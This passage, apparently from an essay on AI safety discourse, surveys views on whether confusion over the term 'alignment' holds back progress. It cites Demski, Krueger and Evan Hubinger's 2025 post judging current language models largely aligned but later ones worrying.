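Demski, who had good reason to complain, says that confusion about "many of the relevant concepts, such as human values" holds up progress in AI safety, which is a complaint about unsolved philosophy and not about labels. Krueger blames the stretching of the word "alignment" for complacency, but not for the closing of any team. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about the alignment of later ones. He first wrote the piece for colleagues at the company, and those he thanked for comments included Leike, who works on alignment, and Lindsey, who works on interpretability.
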